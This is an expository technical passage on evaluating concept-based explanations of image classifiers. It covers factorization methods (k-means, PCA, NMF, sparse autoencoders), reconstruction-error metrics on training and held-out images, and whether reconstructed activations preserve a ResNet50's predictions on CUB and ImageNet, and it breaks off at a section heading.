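# Testing concept-based explanations of vision models: reconstruction error and human judgements of interpretability

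## What concept extraction produces and what has to be tested

Concept-based explanation describes what happens inside a neural network that processes images. Such a network turns a photograph into long lists of numbers before it produces an answer, and a single number may not correspond to anything a person could point to. Concept-based methods search these lists for a smaller set of recurring patterns, called concepts, and present each one through example images that a viewer might label "striped wing" or "hooked beak". Interest in these methods grew partly from dissatisfaction with heatmaps, which show which pixels influenced an answer but not what about those pixels mattered. *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) describes a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon that a standard classifier labelled "shovel". The method attributed the mistake to two concepts typical of shovel pictures,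 dirt and the ski trousers that people often wear to clear snow.

A concept-based explanation involves two claims: that the extracted patterns are part of what the network computes, and that people can understand them. There is usually less evidence for the second. Klotz (2026) observes in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* that work on sparse autoencoders, the newest family of extraction methods, has relied largely on proxy metrics or on looking at examples, and much less on measuring whether the concepts match ones that people recognise.

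### From a photograph to a matrix

ResNet50 is a widely used image network that can be trained to name bird species. When it processes a photograph of a blue jay at 224 by 224 pixels, its last convolutional layer outputs a grid of 7 by 7 positions, with 2,048 numbers at each position. The numbers at one position form a vector, called an activation, that describes one patch of the photograph, such as the one containing the wing. Vision transformers, a later design, produce similar vectors by cutting the image into patches at the start and carrying one vector per patch through the network.

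Choosing a layer splits the network into *h*, everything up to that layer, and *g*, everything after it. The whole classifier is then f(x) = g(h(x)), and the activations are the vectors h(x). Concept extraction works only on these vectors and changes neither *h* nor *g*. The split also lets an evaluator feed *g* a rebuilt vector in place of the original and check whether the network still predicts "blue jay".

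In a ResNet50 cut at its last convolutional layer, *g* just averages the 49 vectors and takes a weighted sum for each species. A concept's weight in a species score is therefore the same for every photograph, which is why Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020) prefer this layer in *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*.

Now stack the activations of many photographs as the rows of a matrix A. Thirty photographs of blue jays give 30 × 49 = 1,470 rows of 2,048 numbers each. Concept extraction approximates this matrix by a product of two smaller ones:

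A ≈ UVᵀ

Each column of V is one concept, a direction in the 2,048-dimensional space of activations, and V as a whole is the dictionary. Each row of U is a code, which gives the amount of every concept in one patch. For patch *i* and a dictionary of *k* concepts, the approximation reads

aᵢ ≈ uᵢ₁v₁ + uᵢ₂v₂ + … + uᵢₖvₖ

With 20 concepts, a patch's 2,048 numbers shrink to 20. The part of A that the product fails to recover is the reconstruction error. (The letters vary from paper to paper. Zhang and colleagues use V for the activations themselves and U for the error, which can trip up anyone who reads two papers side by side.)

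### Four families of method

Many pairs U and V approximate A, so a method needs a rule for choosing among them. Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023) showed in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* that the common methods all minimise the squared difference between A and UVᵀ but differ in the constraint they place on the two matrices. This constraint determines what kind of thing a concept can be.

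The strictest method is k-means clustering, where every row of U contains a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. Each patch belongs to exactly one concept, which is the average of the activations in its cluster. A patch that shows both a wing and a branch must therefore be assigned to one or the other. Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019) used k-means in ACE, the method they introduced in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*. ACE cuts about 50 images of a class into segments at three levels of detail, enlarges each segment to the network's normal input size, runs it through the network, clusters the resulting activations and discards the outliers. *Post-hoc Self-explanation of CNNs*, a 2026 paper on a related method, argues that ACE explains regions of images rather than the network's internal concepts, because the segmentation runs independently of the network. Enlarged segments also differ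 from the images used to train the network. Zhang and colleagues avoid both problems in their k-means baseline by clustering the patch activations directly.

Principal component analysis (PCA) requires the concepts to be perpendicular to one another and of unit length, VᵀV = I, but does not constrain the codes. By the Eckart–Young–Mirsky theorem, no other dictionary of the same size reconstructs the matrix PCA was fitted to with a smaller squared error. However, nearly every concept is present in every patch, often in a negative amount, and a negative amount of a concept such as a wing pattern is hard to interpret. PCA also chooses the concepts that account for the most variation. If every picture of a dog contains a dog's head, the head contributes little variation, and PCA may leave it out of the explanation of "dog".

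Non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) allows no negative numbers in U or V. Concepts can therefore only add up, never cancel, so they tend to represent parts of things. This suits networks whose activations are never negative, as in a ResNet50. Two well-known methods that use NMF are ICE, from Zhang and colleagues, and CRAFT. ICE factorises the vectors at each position of the grid. CRAFT takes random crops of the images, averages the grid for each crop, and factorises those averages. For a new photograph, CRAFT keeps V fixed and finds the non-negative code that best reconstructs the new activation, so a dictionary can be scored on images not used to fit it.

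An invented layer with only two numbers per patch makes the differences visible. Suppose a patch has the activation (3, 2).

- k-means, with cluster centres at (4, 1) and (1, 3), rebuilds it as the nearer centre, (4, 1).
- PCA, with the perpendicular directions (1, 1) and (1, −1), left unscaled here to keep the arithmetic short, uses 2.5 of one and 0.5 of the other and recovers it exactly. It recovers a second patch, (1, 3), exactly as well, but needs 2 of the first direction and *minus* 1 of the second.
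- NMF, with the parts (1, 0) and (1, 1), recovers (3, 2) from one of the first and two of the second. It cannot reach (1, 3), because that would take a negative amount of (1, 0), and the best it can do is (2, 2).

So the constraint that may make NMF's concepts easier to read also makes its reconstructions somewhat less accurate. Fel, Boutin and colleagues found the same ordering on real networks, with PCA reconstructing activations best, but they judged NMF's concepts more interpretable, citing earlier human studies.

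Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are the fourth family. A small network, the encoder, computes the codes from the activation, and a linear decoder, whose weights are the dictionary, reconstructs the activation from the codes. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025) compute the code as ReLU(W(a − b) + c), where W, b and c are learned and ReLU sets negative values to zero. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the code, so that only a few concepts are active at once; other versions simply cap the number. The dictionaries are large; Stevens and colleagues use 24,576 entries to cover all of a network's images, whereas Zhang and colleagues fit between 5 and 50 concepts to one class at a time.

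SAEs train in batches with the same software as other neural networks, which is much of their appeal at this scale. *Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) reports that SAEs reconstruct activations better than the older methods when both are allowed the same number of concepts per activation, but that SAEs are less stable. A second training run from a different random start can produce a substantially different dictionary.

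### What a person sees

A column of V is a list of 2,048 numbers that is hard to interpret directly, so researchers usually rank images by how much of the concept their codes contain and show the viewer the top few. ICE also highlights the concept in each image by laying its codes over the 7 by 7 grid, rescaling them to run from 0 to 1, and marking the area above 0.5. CRAFT shows the crops with the highest codes and traces the concept back to individual pixels. With an SAE on a vision transformer, the highlighted units are the patches.

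Some systems also name the concepts they extract. *CFM* (2026) produces named and localised concepts from CLIP, a model trained on images paired with text, and its user study collected judgements from five paid online workers on each of about 1,000 units. Most extraction methods do not provide names. The survey *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision* (Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues, 2024) points out that someone still has to label what the method finds, and that some of it may have no sensible label.

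The viewer therefore judges a selection of images, and the selection can mislead. Stevens and colleagues searched for a "Brazil" concept in DINOv2, a network trained on images without text. They found a concept that responded to Brazilian scenes, but the ImageNet pictures that activated it most strongly were of lamps. If they had looked only at the first set of pictures, they would have given the concept the wrong name.

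A highlighted square may not contain the evidence behind the code, because in a ResNet50 the vector at one grid position can draw on most or all of the photograph, as Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) note in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*. Even when a concept's top images are perfectly coherent, the concept may not affect the network's output, a caution that *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) repeats from earlier work. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) responds by adding reconstructions with the concept turned down and turned up. In its experiments, the top images show the settings in which a concept occurs, and the altered reconstructions help isolate the visual property it controls.

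### The two datasets

Most of the relevant published numbers on these methods come from two image collections. *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*, by Wah, Branson and colleagues, describes one of them, CUB-200-2011, which contains 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. The annotations cover 312 yes-or-no attributes in 28 groups (belly colour accounts for 15 attributes) and the positions of 15 body parts. The split that TensorFlow distributes has 5,994 training and 5,794 test photographs, or roughly 30 and 29 per species.

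The main reason to use these photographs is their attribute labels. If an extracted concept looks like "blue wing", an evaluator can check it against the photographs with that label, without recruiting participants. The labels are rough, though, because only one online worker judged the attributes of each photograph.

ImageNet is broader and far larger. The version in general use since 2012 has 1,000 classes, from dog breeds to shovels, with 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*). The organisers keep the test labels hidden, so researchers normally test on the validation set, as *Ristretto* (2016), a paper on compressing networks, explains. A dictionary fitted to one class therefore has 732 to 1,300 training images and 50 held-out images.

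The two collections complement each other. ImageNet offers variety and well-known pretrained networks, but its labels name and locate objects without describing their colours or parts. CUB has those descriptions, but only for birds. Caltech warns on its page for the dataset that some CUB photographs also appear in ImageNet. Zhang and colleagues, like many others, started their bird classifier from ImageNet weights, so the network may already have been trained on a CUB test photograph that is new to the dictionary.

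### Concepts with names fixed in advance

CUB is also the standard benchmark for concept bottleneck models, whose results are easy to confuse with those of extraction methods. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) train a network to predict attributes that were named before training, then to predict the species from those predicted attributes alone. A user can correct an attribute by hand and see how the predicted species changes. An extraction method instead finds directions in an existing network, which are named afterwards.

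For CUB, Koh and colleagues kept 112 of the attributes and set their labels by majority vote within each species, so all blue jays have the same labels. Their models got about 3% of these labels wrong. When they used a linear probe to predict the same attributes from an ordinary bird classifier, the error was 9.3%. An ordinary network evidently does not organize its information by these attributes, and there is no reason to expect concept extraction to return them.

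A named concept may also respond to things its name does not describe. Saralajew and colleagues found that the majority-vote labels match the original labels for each photograph in only about 82% of cases. The mismatches often occur because the part in question is out of view. A model that predicts the voted labels with 97% accuracy must therefore be getting some of them from other clues to the species, so its score for "curved beak" may depend partly on features other than the beak.

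### Faithful and meaningful

Here a concept is any direction that some method has proposed, whether or not people can interpret it or the network relies on it. A definition quoted in Lee and colleagues' survey requires concepts to be both interpretable by humans and important for the model's decision, but this assumes the properties that have to be tested. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation built from such directions reflects what the network computes. Interpretability is the degree to which people can recognise, locate, name or use a concept in a stated task. Zhang and colleagues make much the same distinction between what they call fidelity and interpretability, and they warn that improving one can damage the other.

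An explanation can be accurate to the model and make sense to people, and still be surprising. Ghorbani and colleagues found that the most important concept for ImageNet's "basketball" class was the players' jerseys, ahead of the ball. They found a jersey in 48 of the 50 training images they checked.

Concepts can be faithful to the network without being meaningful to people. Suppose the dictionary has 2,048 entries, one for each number in the activation. The codes are then the activations themselves, so the reconstruction error is zero and the network's predictions don't change. In the last layer of a ResNet50, the weight of each entry in each species score is also known exactly. But each "concept" is now a single unit of the network, and single units often respond to several unrelated things, so looking at the top images often doesn't help a person understand the concept.

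ACE's analysis of police vans shows the opposite case. Asphalt appears in almost every picture of a police van, so its segments form a coherent cluster that anyone would recognise as road surface. Ghorbani and colleagues scored each concept by the share of a class's images for which a small push towards the concept raises the class score. By this measure, the lettering on the van was important but the asphalt was not. An explanation that cited asphalt as a reason for the answer "police van" would therefore be clear but wrong about the network.

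The activations must still contain information about asphalt, since the clustering found it there. Reconstruction error covers everything in the activations, whether or not the rest of the network uses it. A dictionary without the asphalt direction would have a higher reconstruction error on images of police vans, even if every prediction stayed the same.

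## Measuring reconstruction error on training and held-out images

Evaluators usually measure reconstruction error first, because it requires only activations, without participants or attribute labels. But an extraction method chooses its dictionary to make this error small on its training images, so a low error on those images is weak evidence. Measuring the error on held-out images, which were not used to fit the dictionary, is a fairer test.

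### Fitting the dictionary, then freezing it

The evaluator divides the photographs into a training set and a held-out set and runs both through the same network. The extraction method fits the dictionary V to the training activations, and V then stays fixed. For each held-out activation, the evaluator computes a code, multiplies it by V and compares the result with the original activation. Repeating the calculation on the training activations gives a training error to compare with the held-out error. Zhang and colleagues split their images this way for ICE, but they scored the network's predictions rather than the activations.

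How to compute a held-out code depends on the method. With k-means, the evaluator picks the nearest stored cluster centre. PCA subtracts the mean of the training activations, projects onto the concepts and adds the mean back. NMF requires solving a small optimisation problem for each patch, and an SAE runs its encoder. *SCoCCA* (Gordon, Levi and Gilboa, 2026) uses CLIP embeddings, which have one vector per image, and finds each new code by minimising the squared error plus a penalty on the size of the code. If the evaluator instead reruns the whole factorisation on the held-out images, the method fits a new dictionary to them, and the result is a training error.

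Held-out reconstruction error tests whether directions learned from some photographs are enough to rebuild the activations of others. This is not prediction in the usual sense, because the code always comes from the held-out activation itself. Training an SAE fits the encoder as well as the dictionary, so a high held-out error may mean that the dictionary lacks the right direction or that the encoder failed to use it. To tell these apart, an evaluator can keep the SAE's dictionary and search for the best code with the same number of active entries.

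Any image used to choose the concepts or settings counts as a training image. Gong, Zhang and Dou (2026), in *Concepts from Representations*, start from a pool of named candidate concepts and repeatedly add the one that most reduces reconstruction error on a sample of training images. Because the concepts were chosen to reduce the error on that sample, it will be lower there than on new images. Tuning the number of concepts or the sparsity penalty has the same effect on the images used for tuning. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* avoids the problem by splitting 10,000 aircraft photographs into 80% for training, 10% for model selection and 10% for the final score.

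### The formulas

Write Â for the rebuilt activations, Ā for a matrix with the mean activation in every row, and ‖·‖² for the sum of the squares of all the entries in a matrix. For *n* activations of *p* numbers each, the common measures are:

- mean squared error (MSE) = ‖A − Â‖² / (n × p)
- relative ℓ2 error = ‖A − Â‖ / ‖A‖
- R² = 1 − ‖A − Â‖² / ‖A − Ā‖²

MSE depends on the scale of the activations. If one layer's activations are ten times larger than another's but otherwise identical, its MSE is a hundred times larger. MSEs from different layers or models therefore can't be compared directly, which is why the aircraft study prefers explained variance, a measure related to R². Papers also differ in what they divide the summed squared error by. Some divide by *n* alone, which makes the figure 2,048 times larger in a ResNet50, and others report the undivided sum.

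Relative error and R² do not change when all the activations grow or shrink together, so they survive a change of layer or model in that respect. They differ in their baseline. A relative error of 1 is what an evaluator would get by rebuilding every activation as zero, while an R² of 0 is what comes from rebuilding every activation as the mean. In a layer with no negative activations the mean can be far from zero, and a dictionary that recovers little more than the mean can then have a low relative error. R² gives no credit for this. The two are linked by

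1 − R² = (relative error)² × ‖A‖² / ‖A − Ā‖²

so a reader can convert one into the other only if the paper also gives that last ratio.

Neither measure accounts for how many directions the activations vary along. Twenty concepts can almost perfectly reconstruct a layer whose activations vary along a dozen directions, but they will do badly on one whose activations vary along hundreds. A higher R² in one network than in another may therefore reflect differences between the networks more than the extraction method.

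### A worked example

If the training activations are (4, 0), (3, 1) and (5, 0), and the dictionary has a single concept, (1, 0), then the best codes are 4, 3 and 5. The rebuilt activations are (4, 0), (3, 0) and (5, 0). Only the second differs from the original, by 1 in one entry, so the total squared error is 1.

Dividing the total squared error of 1 by the six entries gives an MSE of 0.17. The squared lengths of the activations add up to 16 + 10 + 25 = 51, so the relative error is √(1/51), or 0.14. The mean activation is (4, 0.33), and the squared distances from it add up to 2.67, so R² is 1 − 1/2.67 = 0.625.

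If we keep the concept fixed and rebuild two held-out activations, (3, 2) and (1, 2), we get (3, 0) and (1, 0). Each is off by 2 in the second entry, so the total squared error is 8.

| | MSE | Relative error | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.625 |
| Held-out | 2 | 0.67 | −3 |

The gap between the rows shows that the held-out activations contain something the dictionary has no direction for. In the training set the second number was almost always zero, so ignoring it added little error. The gap alone is not enough to determine why the second number is larger in the new photographs. The cause could be a background that was rare in the training images, or a change in how the network responds to images it was not trained on.

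Relative error and R² also differ on how bad the held-out result is. By relative error, the dictionary is better than no reconstruction, since it recovers 10 of the 18 units of squared length. By R², it is much worse than rebuilding both held-out activations as their mean, (2, 2), which would leave a squared error of only 2, against the dictionary's 8. Yet the concept captures the first number, which is all that distinguishes the two activations, and misses only the offset of (0, 2) that they share.

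Small differences in definition can change these scores substantially. If the evaluator uses the training mean as the baseline for R², the held-out figure rises from −3 to 0.49. A common version of "explained variance" subtracts the average error before scoring. Because the error here is the same for both activations, that version gives a perfect 1. Averaging the relative errors of individual activations, instead of pooling them as above, gives 0.11 for training and 0.72 for held-out. A paper that reports any of these numbers should also give the formula.

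### Thirty photographs of a blue jay

Many extraction methods fit a separate dictionary to each class. On CUB, a class has only about 30 training photographs, which give roughly 1,470 activations, each a vector of 2,048 numbers called channels. Because there are fewer activations than channels, a dictionary could in principle memorise all of them. For example, a PCA dictionary of 1,470 concepts would reconstruct every training activation exactly but have no direction for the remaining 578 dimensions, where a new photograph could differ. An ImageNet class with 1,300 training photographs gives about 64,000 activations, or 31 per channel, so a dictionary could not memorise them unless it covered almost the whole space.

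In practice, nobody extracts 1,470 concepts for one class. ICE uses 5 to 50, which makes overfitting milder, but the number of patches still exaggerates how much evidence there is. The 49 patches of one photograph share the same bird, background and lighting, and each patch's vector can draw on most of the picture. The sample for testing whether a pattern recurs across blue jays is therefore closer to the 30 photographs than to the 1,470 patches. A method with 20 concepts and 30 photographs can use one concept to represent a bird feeder that appears in only one photograph, which lowers the training error but doesn't improve the reconstruction of new photographs.

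Averaging each photograph's grid into one vector makes the problem worse because it leaves only 30 vectors per species. After PCA subtracts their mean, 29 concepts are enough to reconstruct all 30 exactly. CRAFT's random crops provide more vectors, but they come from the same photographs.

Overfitting also looks different in PCA than in a classifier, where test error typically starts to rise at some point as the model grows. PCA's held-out error never rises as the dictionary grows, because the dictionary with 21 concepts contains the one with 20, and an extra direction cannot move the projection further from the original. The warning sign is instead a training error that falls much faster than the held-out error. With NMF and k-means, held-out error can rise, because they generally find a new set of concepts at each size.

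One remedy is to fit a single dictionary to all 200 species, which gives about 294,000 training activations. SAEs are usually trained on this many or far more. Fel, Lubana and colleagues trained theirs on all of ImageNet, with over 250 million patch activations per pass through the data for DINOv2. A dictionary of a few thousand concepts probably couldn't memorise that many. But when the species are pooled, each contributes only about 1/200 of the error, so devoting a concept to markings that only one species has would reduce the total error very little.

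### When the network has already seen the training images

A gap between training and held-out error can come from the network rather than the dictionary. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned their ImageNet network on CUB, training it further to identify bird species. Fine-tuning adjusts the network's weights to classify the training photographs correctly, and networks tend to draw the activations of each class together in their last layer. The activations of new photographs may be less tightly grouped. The fine-tuned network misclassified 15.81% of its evaluation photographs, and a blue jay misclassified as another species probably has activations unlike those of the training blue jays. A dictionary fitted to the tight groups would then have a higher error on new photographs even if it had not overfitted.

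An evaluator can separate the two effects by holding out some of the network's training images when fitting the dictionary. Suppose the method fits its dictionary on 25 of a species' 30 training photographs. The network has also trained on the other five, so the rise in error from the 25 to the five measures how much the dictionary overfits. The further rise from the five to the 29 test photographs measures the effect of the network's training. Five photographs of one species give a noisy estimate, but across 200 species there are 1,000 held-out photographs.

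ImageNet has the same problem. A standard ResNet50 was trained on the training images that researchers use to fit dictionaries, but not on the validation images they use to score those dictionaries.

In the aircraft study, explained variance was 0.9978 on test photographs that were not used to train either the fine-tuned network or the SAE. The study doesn't report explained variance on the training images, but it cannot exceed 1, so it can be at most 0.0022 higher than the test score. The high test score is enough to rule out serious overfitting, which a high training score alone could not do. The test score is weaker evidence about the concepts, because a dictionary of 8,192 entries for 768 channels is large enough to reconstruct everything.

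Papers from 2025 and 2026 seldom report training and held-out errors together for CUB or ImageNet. It is therefore unclear how much per-species dictionaries overfit on CUB in practice, but the arithmetic is a good reason to check.

### Why PCA has the lowest training error

PCA's advantage on the training set is mathematically guaranteed. With a dictionary of *k* concepts, every rebuilt activation is a combination of the same *k* vectors, whatever rule governs the codes, so all rebuilt activations lie in a space of at most *k* dimensions. The closest point in that space to an activation is its perpendicular projection. By Pythagoras, the total squared error of these projections is the total squared length of the activations minus that of the projections. The best dictionary is therefore the one whose space gives the projections the greatest total squared length.

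The matrix AᵀA has a set of perpendicular directions, its eigenvectors, and the eigenvalues σ₁² ≥ σ₂² ≥ … give the squared length of the activations along each. A *k*-dimensional space contains some share wᵢ of each direction, between 0 and 1, and the shares add up to *k*. The squared length that it keeps is

w₁σ₁² + w₂σ₂² + w₃σ₃² + …

This sum is largest when the first *k* shares are 1 and the rest are 0, that is, when the dictionary consists of the first *k* eigenvectors. The smallest possible error is therefore σ²ₖ₊₁ + σ²ₖ₊₂ + …, the contribution of the remaining directions. This result is the Eckart–Young–Mirsky theorem. PCA applies it after subtracting the mean, which can only lower the error. NMF and k-means use dictionaries of the same size but add restrictions, so their error cannot be lower than PCA's.

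In the worked example, the best single direction without subtracting the mean is roughly (1, 0.06). It reduces the total training error from 1 to 0.82 because it tilts slightly towards the odd activation, (3, 1). For a new activation such as (6, 0), the plain concept (1, 0) gives no error, while the tilted direction gives an error of 0.13. The theorem applies only to the matrix PCA was fitted to, so another method may have a lower error on held-out images.

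It also assumes a fixed number of concepts, which is the wrong basis for comparison with an SAE. If the SAE has 2,000 concepts and the activations have 768 channels, PCA would need only 768 concepts to reconstruct the activations exactly. The SAE limits how many concepts are active at once, and each patch can use a different selection, so the rebuilt activations do not have to lie in one low-dimensional subspace.

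### The 2023 comparison

In 2023, Fel, Boutin and colleagues published a comparison of the older methods that became a reference. They applied PCA, NMF and k-means to the last layer of three networks and averaged the results over ten ImageNet classes. These figures are for ResNet50. Lower is better in every column except sparsity.

| Method | Relative ℓ2 error | Sparsity | FID | Out-of-distribution score |
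|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.54 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.36 |
| NMF | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| k-means | 0.66 | 0.95 | 0.21 | 0.29 |

PCA has the lowest relative error, as expected from the theorem, and the methods rank in the same order in the other two networks. The more informative result is that restricting NMF to non-negative numbers raises its error above PCA's by only 0.03 here, and by no more than that in the other networks. But all the errors are large. If the column shows the ratio of lengths defined above, PCA recovers about 71% of the squared length of the activations, NMF 68% and k-means 56%.

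The paper describes sparsity as the proportion of non-zero entries in a code, but its scores only make sense as the proportion of zeros. PCA uses every concept for every activation and scores 0.00. K-means uses exactly one concept per activation, so its score of 0.95 implies 20 concepts per class. NMF's score of 0.44 then means that about 11 of the 20 are active in a typical code.

FID here means the Wasserstein distance between the original activations and the rebuilt ones, which measures how far one cloud of points would have to move to match the other. The abbreviation normally stands for Fréchet inception distance, a score for generated images. K-means scores slightly better than PCA in EfficientNetV2 (0.46 against 0.47), even though it reduces the whole cloud to 20 points, which should worsen its score. In ResNet50, it trails PCA and ties with NMF.

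The out-of-distribution score is based on the distance from a rebuilt activation to the nearest real ones. PCA does worst because it can produce values that the network never produces. In the worked example, PCA with the mean subtracted rebuilds (5, 0) as (4.92, −0.16), but a layer that ends in a ReLU cannot output −0.16. K-means always returns the centre of a cluster, which tends to lie near real activations.

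The paper gives no formula for its relative error. It also does not specify whether it scored images outside the fitting set, so it is unclear how far these errors apply to new images. It reports 16,000 images per class, but ImageNet has at most 1,300 training photographs in any class, so the set presumably contains many crops or altered copies of each one. Anyone who builds a held-out set from such material should divide the photographs before cropping them, so that crops of the same photograph don't end up in both the fitting and held-out sets.

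Fel, Lubana and colleagues report that SAEs had lower reconstruction error than the older methods. With 2,000 concepts for DINOv2 and 90% of the values in each code equal to zero, a basic SAE reached an R² of 84% and two newer designs reached about 90%. Semi-NMF, a variant of NMF that allows negative activations, reached 67%, and convex NMF, which builds its concepts from real activations, reached 55%. The more stable SAE that the paper proposes reached 89%, almost as high as the two newer designs.

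### Errors that look comparable

The 2023 and 2025 figures aren't directly comparable because they differ in nearly everything that affects the error. The choice of network can change the error more than the choice of method. In the 2023 comparison, PCA's relative error is 0.54 in ResNet50 and 0.73 in MobileNetV2, a bigger difference than that between PCA and k-means in either network. The choice of layer also matters within ResNet50, where the last block generally scored best on the paper's metrics.

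A larger dictionary usually has a lower error, so a comparison should use the same number of concepts for each method or, better, plot the error over a range of sizes. For sparse methods, the number of active concepts per input must also be the same. A penalty on the code increases the error even when the dictionary contains the right concept, because it shrinks the code. Gordon and colleagues minimise half the squared error plus λ times the sum of the absolute code values. With the concept (1, 0) and λ = 0.5, each code in the worked example is 0.5 too small, at 3.5, 2.5 and 4.5. Although the dictionary is the same, the training MSE rises from 0.17 to 0.29 and R² drops from 0.625 to 0.34.

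Centring is easier to overlook. *ConSim* (2025) explains that PCA subtracts the mean from the activations before factorising them, while NMF factorises them as they are. The mean acts as an extra concept for PCA, but it isn't included in the number of concepts. In the worked example, PCA with one concept and the mean has an MSE of 0.02 on the training activations and 0.25 on the held-out ones, while the concept (1, 0) alone has MSEs of 0.17 and 2. Some of that improvement is luck, because the held-out activations lie close to PCA's line, but a fair comparison would either give NMF the mean as well or allow it one more concept.

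Fel, Lubana and colleagues go further and standardise every channel, subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Channels that vary little then count as much as channels that vary a lot. On the data used to compute the means and standard deviations, the MSE equals 1 − R², so an R² of 0.90 corresponds to an MSE of 0.10 whatever the original scale, which isn't true of an MSE computed on raw activations.

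The error also depends on whether the activations describe patches or whole images. If the three training activations are patches of one photograph, their average is (4, 0.33), and the concept rebuilds it as (4, 0). The relative error is 0.08 for the average, compared with 0.14 for the separate patches, because averaging dilutes the error in the second patch. Errors in different patches can also partly cancel. But a whole-image vector computed by the network itself is not an average and may be harder to rebuild. In one of the SAEs that Fel, Lubana and colleagues trained on DINOv2, the error was about the same for all patches and highest for the whole-image vector.

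Some studies use a different measure for each method. *Interpretable 3D Neural Object Volumes for Robust Conceptual Reasoning* (2025) plots the within-cluster sum of squares for k-means, cumulative explained variance for PCA and reconstruction error for NMF. These measures can be used to choose the size of each dictionary, but not to rank the methods. The k-means measure would be easy to convert to the same scale as PCA's explained variance, because the within-cluster sum of squares is the squared reconstruction error of k-means, and dividing it by the total squared distance from the mean gives 1 − R².

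## Checking that reconstructed activations preserve the model's predictions

Reconstruction error weights all directions in activation space equally, although the later layers of the network depend on some more than others. An evaluator can find out which errors change the model's predictions by passing the reconstructed activations through those layers and comparing the results with the original predictions.

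### Replace, rerun, compare

The test adds one step to the measurement of held-out error. After reconstructing a photograph's activations A as Â, the evaluator runs *g* on both A and Â and compares the predictions. The prediction from A is the reference, whether or not it is correct. If the network mistakes a blue jay for a bluebird, a faithful reconstruction should lead to the same mistake.

Zhang and colleagues use two measures for ICE. Write F(x) for the network's output on photograph *x* and F̂(x) for its output on the rebuilt activations:

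- label agreement = the share of photographs for which F(x) and F̂(x) have the same top class
- relative score error = Σ|F(x) − F̂(x)| / Σ|F(x)|

The second measure uses the score of the correct class, before the softmax function turns scores into probabilities. By both measures, PCA agreed best with the original network, NMF was a close second and k-means agreed least.

Label agreement and relative score error can give different results. Suppose the network scores a photograph 12 for "blue jay" and 9 for "bluebird", and the rebuilt activations give 10 and 9.5. The predicted label is still "blue jay", but its lead has shrunk from 3 to 0.5, and the relative error in its score is 2/12, or 17%. Relative error also has a weakness, because adding 100 to every class score would cut it to 2/112, or under 2%, without changing any prediction or probability.

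When each class has its own dictionary, choosing the blue jay dictionary to rebuild a blue jay's activations already reveals the correct class. Even with no concepts, PCA would rebuild every blue jay as the average blue jay, which the network would almost certainly label correctly. ICE instead computes each class's score from an activation rebuilt with that class's dictionary, and considers only the top five classes as candidates.

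Some studies report accuracy or loss on the rebuilt activations, which is a weaker test than agreement with the original predictions. If a network labels 84 of 100 photographs correctly, the rebuilt activations could correct all 16 mistakes and introduce 16 new ones, leaving accuracy unchanged but agreement at only 68%. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) reports that CLIP's accuracy stayed nearly the same or rose slightly when sparse reconstructions replaced its whole-image vector. A rise in accuracy means at least some predictions changed. *Prisma* (2025), which describes a toolkit for studying vision transformers, reports cases where inserting SAE reconstructions lowered the model's loss. Those reconstructions may have improved the model, but an explanation is supposed to describe the original model.

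A reconstruction's predictions can also agree closely with the network's on average while losing what makes the network better than a simple model. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, fitted simple surrogates to regression networks, which predict numbers instead of classes. Some surrogates closely matched the network's outputs but did not recover its advantage over simpler models, and in several cases they predicted the data worse than a linear model trained on it directly. The experiments did not involve images, but the same could happen with a bird classifier if most photographs are easy to classify and only a few depend on fine markings.

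### Which part of the error reaches the output

In a ResNet50 cut at its last convolutional layer, where *g* is just an average and a weighted sum, the effect of a reconstruction error on the output has an exact formula. For a class with weights *w*,

score = w · (a₁ + a₂ + … + a₄₉)/49 + b

Here *b* is a constant for the class, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Each activation is its reconstruction plus a residual, aᵢ = âᵢ + eᵢ. Writing â and e for the averages of the reconstructions and residuals over the photograph, the score becomes

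score = w · â + b + w · e

The first two terms are the score that the network gives to the rebuilt activations. The difference between the two scores is therefore w · e, the average residual times the class weights. (Zhang and colleagues write the same equation as GAP(S)PW + GAP(U)W + b, where GAP stands for global average pooling and U is the residual.)

A reconstruction error doesn't affect the score if it cancels in the average, as when a dictionary makes the wing too bright in one patch and too dark by the same amount in another. An error perpendicular to *w* doesn't affect it either, however large, because the product is zero. A bird classifier with 200 species has 200 weight vectors, which span at most 200 of the 2,048 dimensions. That leaves at least 1,848 dimensions perpendicular to all of them, where an error of any size changes no score. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, there are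 at least 1,048 such dimensions.

A change in scores only changes the label if it exceeds the top class's lead. If class 1 leads class 2 by a margin *m*, the rebuilt activations put class 2 ahead when

(w₁ − w₂) · e > m

so an error that shifts both scores equally has no effect on their order.

Reconstruction error limits how much a score can change. The change is at most the length of *w* times the length of *e*, and the length of *e* is at most the root mean square length of the 49 residuals. An error of zero therefore guarantees identical outputs, and a small enough error guarantees the same label. How small it must be depends on the weights and the margin, which reconstruction error does not take into account.

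If the evaluator cuts the network at an earlier layer, *g* is no longer linear. For a small residual, the gradient of the class score replaces *w*, but it differs between photographs, and a larger residual can switch units in later layers on or off. The rerun still works at any layer, but no single formula predicts its result when *g* is nonlinear.

### A wing bar against its background

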